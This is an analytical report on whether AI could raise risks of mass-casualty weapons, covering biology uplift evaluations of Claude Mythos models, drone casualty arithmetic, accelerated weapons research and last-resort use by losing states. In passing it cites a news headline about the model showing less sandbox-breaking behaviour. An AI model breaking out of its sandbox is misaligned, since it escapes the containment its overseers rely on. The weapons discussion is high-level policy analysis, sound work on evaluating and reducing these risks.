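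In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it was not entirely sure of either judgement. When it released Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic had called the CB-2 decision "much less clear" than for previous models. It thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Biology experts who planned attacks with Mythos 5.1 gave it a median usefulness score of 2 out of 4, the score for saving an expert a meaningful amount of time. None rated it as equal to a world-leading specialist. It rarely produced new ideas, its first plans were too optimistic, and it made mistakes that only knowledgeable users caught.

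A defensive exercise gives more reason to think that AI can replace some expertise. Five biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. The graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from the specialists, although the specialists scored slightly higher. Written plans are far from a working product, but a state programme would have the staff and equipment to turn them into experiments.

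*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) agrees that the model is probably below CB-2 but criticises the evidence. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, only three of them assessed chemical weapons, and no outside group checked the decision. The reviewers estimate that human competitors in one automated test had two to ten times more resources than the model.

Anthropic reached the same decision about Mythos 5.2 in November. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agrees, but doubts that tests like these would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. His worry seems justified, because each new model does a little better and nobody outside the company knows what result would cross the threshold.

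Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the public version of the model blocks most biology research tasks and that vetted organisations can apply for wider access. Such blocks may stop an individual, but they would do much less to stop a government that could train its own model or steal one.

Measures that work against any outbreak are therefore more useful against states. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposed better biological surveillance and early warning after an exercise about AI and viruses. If infections double every three days, acting a week earlier means about a fifth as many cases. AI could also help detect outbreaks and design vaccines faster.

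### What limits the killing power of autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons don't reproduce, so the number of people they can kill depends on four things:

deaths = weapons built × share that reach a target × share that get past defences × deaths per weapon that gets through

Suppose a country builds 10 million small drones a year. Half reach a target, 40% of those get past the defences, and half of the drones that get through kill one person each. That is one death for every ten drones built, or a million deaths a year. The war would be among the deadliest in history, but killing a tenth of humanity at that rate would take 800 years.

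Suppose that a drone costs $500 and that it takes ten drones to kill one person. Both numbers are invented for illustration. Killing as many people as a single nuclear warhead does in Xia and colleagues' largest scenario would then take about 800,000 drones, costing $400 million. Killing 800 million people would take 8 billion drones and cost $4 trillion, more than the world spends on its armed forces in a year. Drones would have to be far more effective than this to compete with nuclear weapons or disease.

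AI could raise the limit on production. If robots ran the factories and raised output a hundredfold, the 800 years would shrink to eight. But the factories would need a hundred times as many motors, batteries and explosives, and the enemy would have a strong reason to bomb the factories.

Range and power would be harder to overcome. Small battery-powered drones usually fly for less than an hour, so someone has to bring them fairly close to their targets. Larger aircraft with engines can cross a continent, but they cost more and are easier to shoot down. An attack across an ocean with small drones would need ships, planes or missiles to carry them, and a defender could destroy thousands of drones by hitting one carrier.

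Defences would improve as well. A drone that navigates on its own is harder to jam than one that needs a radio link, but the same software can guide an interceptor. People can also shelter from drones indoors.

The greater danger may be that autonomous weapons could replace soldiers. Germany relied on people to guard, blockade or shoot most of its civilian victims in the Second World War. The Existential Risk Observatory argues that past genocides needed little technology once the killers controlled the population. Machines could enforce that control without a mutiny like the German navy's in 1918.

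Autonomous weapons might remove one of the limits on very large wars that Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky described. A government that needed fewer soldiers could ignore popular pressure for longer and would run out of soldiers more slowly. It would still have to supply its machines with power, parts and ammunition, so the killing would be worst in territory it already held. That makes autonomous weapons a more plausible way to commit genocide in one region than to end civilisation everywhere.

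### Whether AI could compress decades of weapons research

There is a case for worrying about new weapons even if nobody can say what they will be. If AI brings a century of technological progress in a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could, it may also bring a century's worth of new weapons. If inventions as dangerous as the nuclear bomb arrive at random, once a century on average, then compressing a century's progress into a decade raises the chance of at least one in that decade from about 10% to 63%.

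The rate of one per century is little more than a guess from a single example. Since the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s, militaries have spent enormous sums without producing another weapon that clearly could kill as many people as quickly. Perhaps few such weapons are possible, or governments stopped looking because they already had more destructive power than they could use.

Edward Geist gives a reason to favour the second explanation. In The Debrief's *Navigating humanity's greatest challenge yet*, he says that today's nuclear weapons probably could not cause extinction, but that a country that really wanted to could build an arsenal that plausibly would. No country has done so. What governments choose to build therefore matters as much as what AI makes possible.

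The best current evidence on how much AI speeds up research comes from AI companies. Mowshowitz reports that METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that AI was making Anthropic's AI research about 1.9 times faster. At that pace, a century's progress would take about 53 years, so research would have to go more than five times faster still to meet the forecast of a century's progress in a decade. But the pace is still increasing. The day after it released Mythos 5.2, Anthropic told investors that, based on what it expected from future models, it had reached its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research.

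Weapons development is on Anthropic's list of fields in which a similar acceleration could upset the balance of power. It is likely to speed up less than AI research, however, because AI researchers can run most of their experiments on computers, whereas a weapon has to be built and tested:

length of programme = design time / design speed-up + building time / building speed-up

Suppose a programme normally takes 20 years, with 8 for design and analysis and 12 for building and testing:

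| Design speeds up by | Building and testing speed up by | Length of programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | No change | 16.2 years |
| 10 times | No change | 12.8 years |
| 10 times | 2 times | 6.8 years |
| 10 times | 10 times | 2 years |

Even if design took no time, the programme would still last 12 years unless the physical work also got faster. Better simulations could replace some tests, and robots could run others day and night. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that faster laboratory research depends on AI being able to act in the physical world. Anthropic's latest model is much better at controlling robots and beat most specialised systems in a test with a simulated two-armed robot, but this is still far from doing the work of a weapons factory.

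Governments have sped up weapons research without AI. The Manhattan Project tested a nuclear bomb about three years after it began, because the United States spent heavily and pursued several methods at once. Most of the money went on plants to produce the nuclear material, and building those plants took more than better ideas.

Compressing decades of weapons development into a few years therefore seems most plausible for weapons that need little heavy industry, such as cyberweapons and pathogens. In 2024 a group of leading scientists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", which do not yet exist and whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. They feared the bacteria could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Their warning shows that scientists can sometimes recognise a danger early enough to avoid creating it, though a secret military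 programme might ignore such a warning.

### Why a state might use such a weapon only when losing

The Soviet Union never used its biological weapons in combat. A contagious weapon is a poor tool for winning a war, because it could infect the attacker's own people and allies. It also acts slowly, and any country that traced the attack to its source might retaliate with nuclear weapons.

A leader who is about to lose everything may be willing to use a weapon that probably won't save them. Suppose a government thinks it has an 80% chance of staying in power if it fights on with ordinary weapons, but only a 20% chance if it releases a pathogen. It has no reason to release one. If enemy troops then approach the capital, the chances might fall to 2% and 10%. Releasing the pathogen would now look like the better choice, even though the government would still probably lose power. American intelligence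 agencies seem to have reasoned in a similar way about Putin and the Russian troops in Kherson in 2022.

A country facing defeat is more likely to use its deadliest weapons, but far from certain to do so. Germany lost the Second World War with large stocks of nerve gas that it had never used on the battlefield, perhaps because its leaders feared retaliation in kind. Officers may also refuse a final order that would kill their own families.

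A state that already has nuclear weapons would probably use them before a pathogen. A pathogen would be more attractive to a state without nuclear weapons, or to one that thought AI had made its nuclear forces easy to destroy. It would be easier to hide than a submarine fleet, and the state could threaten to release it if attacked. But the threat would deter only enemies who knew about it, and revealing a banned weapon could provoke them to attack.

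If states would use a weapon only as a last resort, decades without use are weak evidence that a stockpile is safe, because few of its owners will have faced total defeat. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a great-power war this century, a 20% chance that a state with such a weapon then faces total defeat, a 10% chance that it uses the weapon and a 10% chance that civilisation fails as a result. The risk that civilisation fails this way is 0.05%. If the stockpile also had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a leak that ended civilisation, the risk from leaks over 75 years would be about 0.075%. On these invented numbers, leaks would be a greater danger than use in war.
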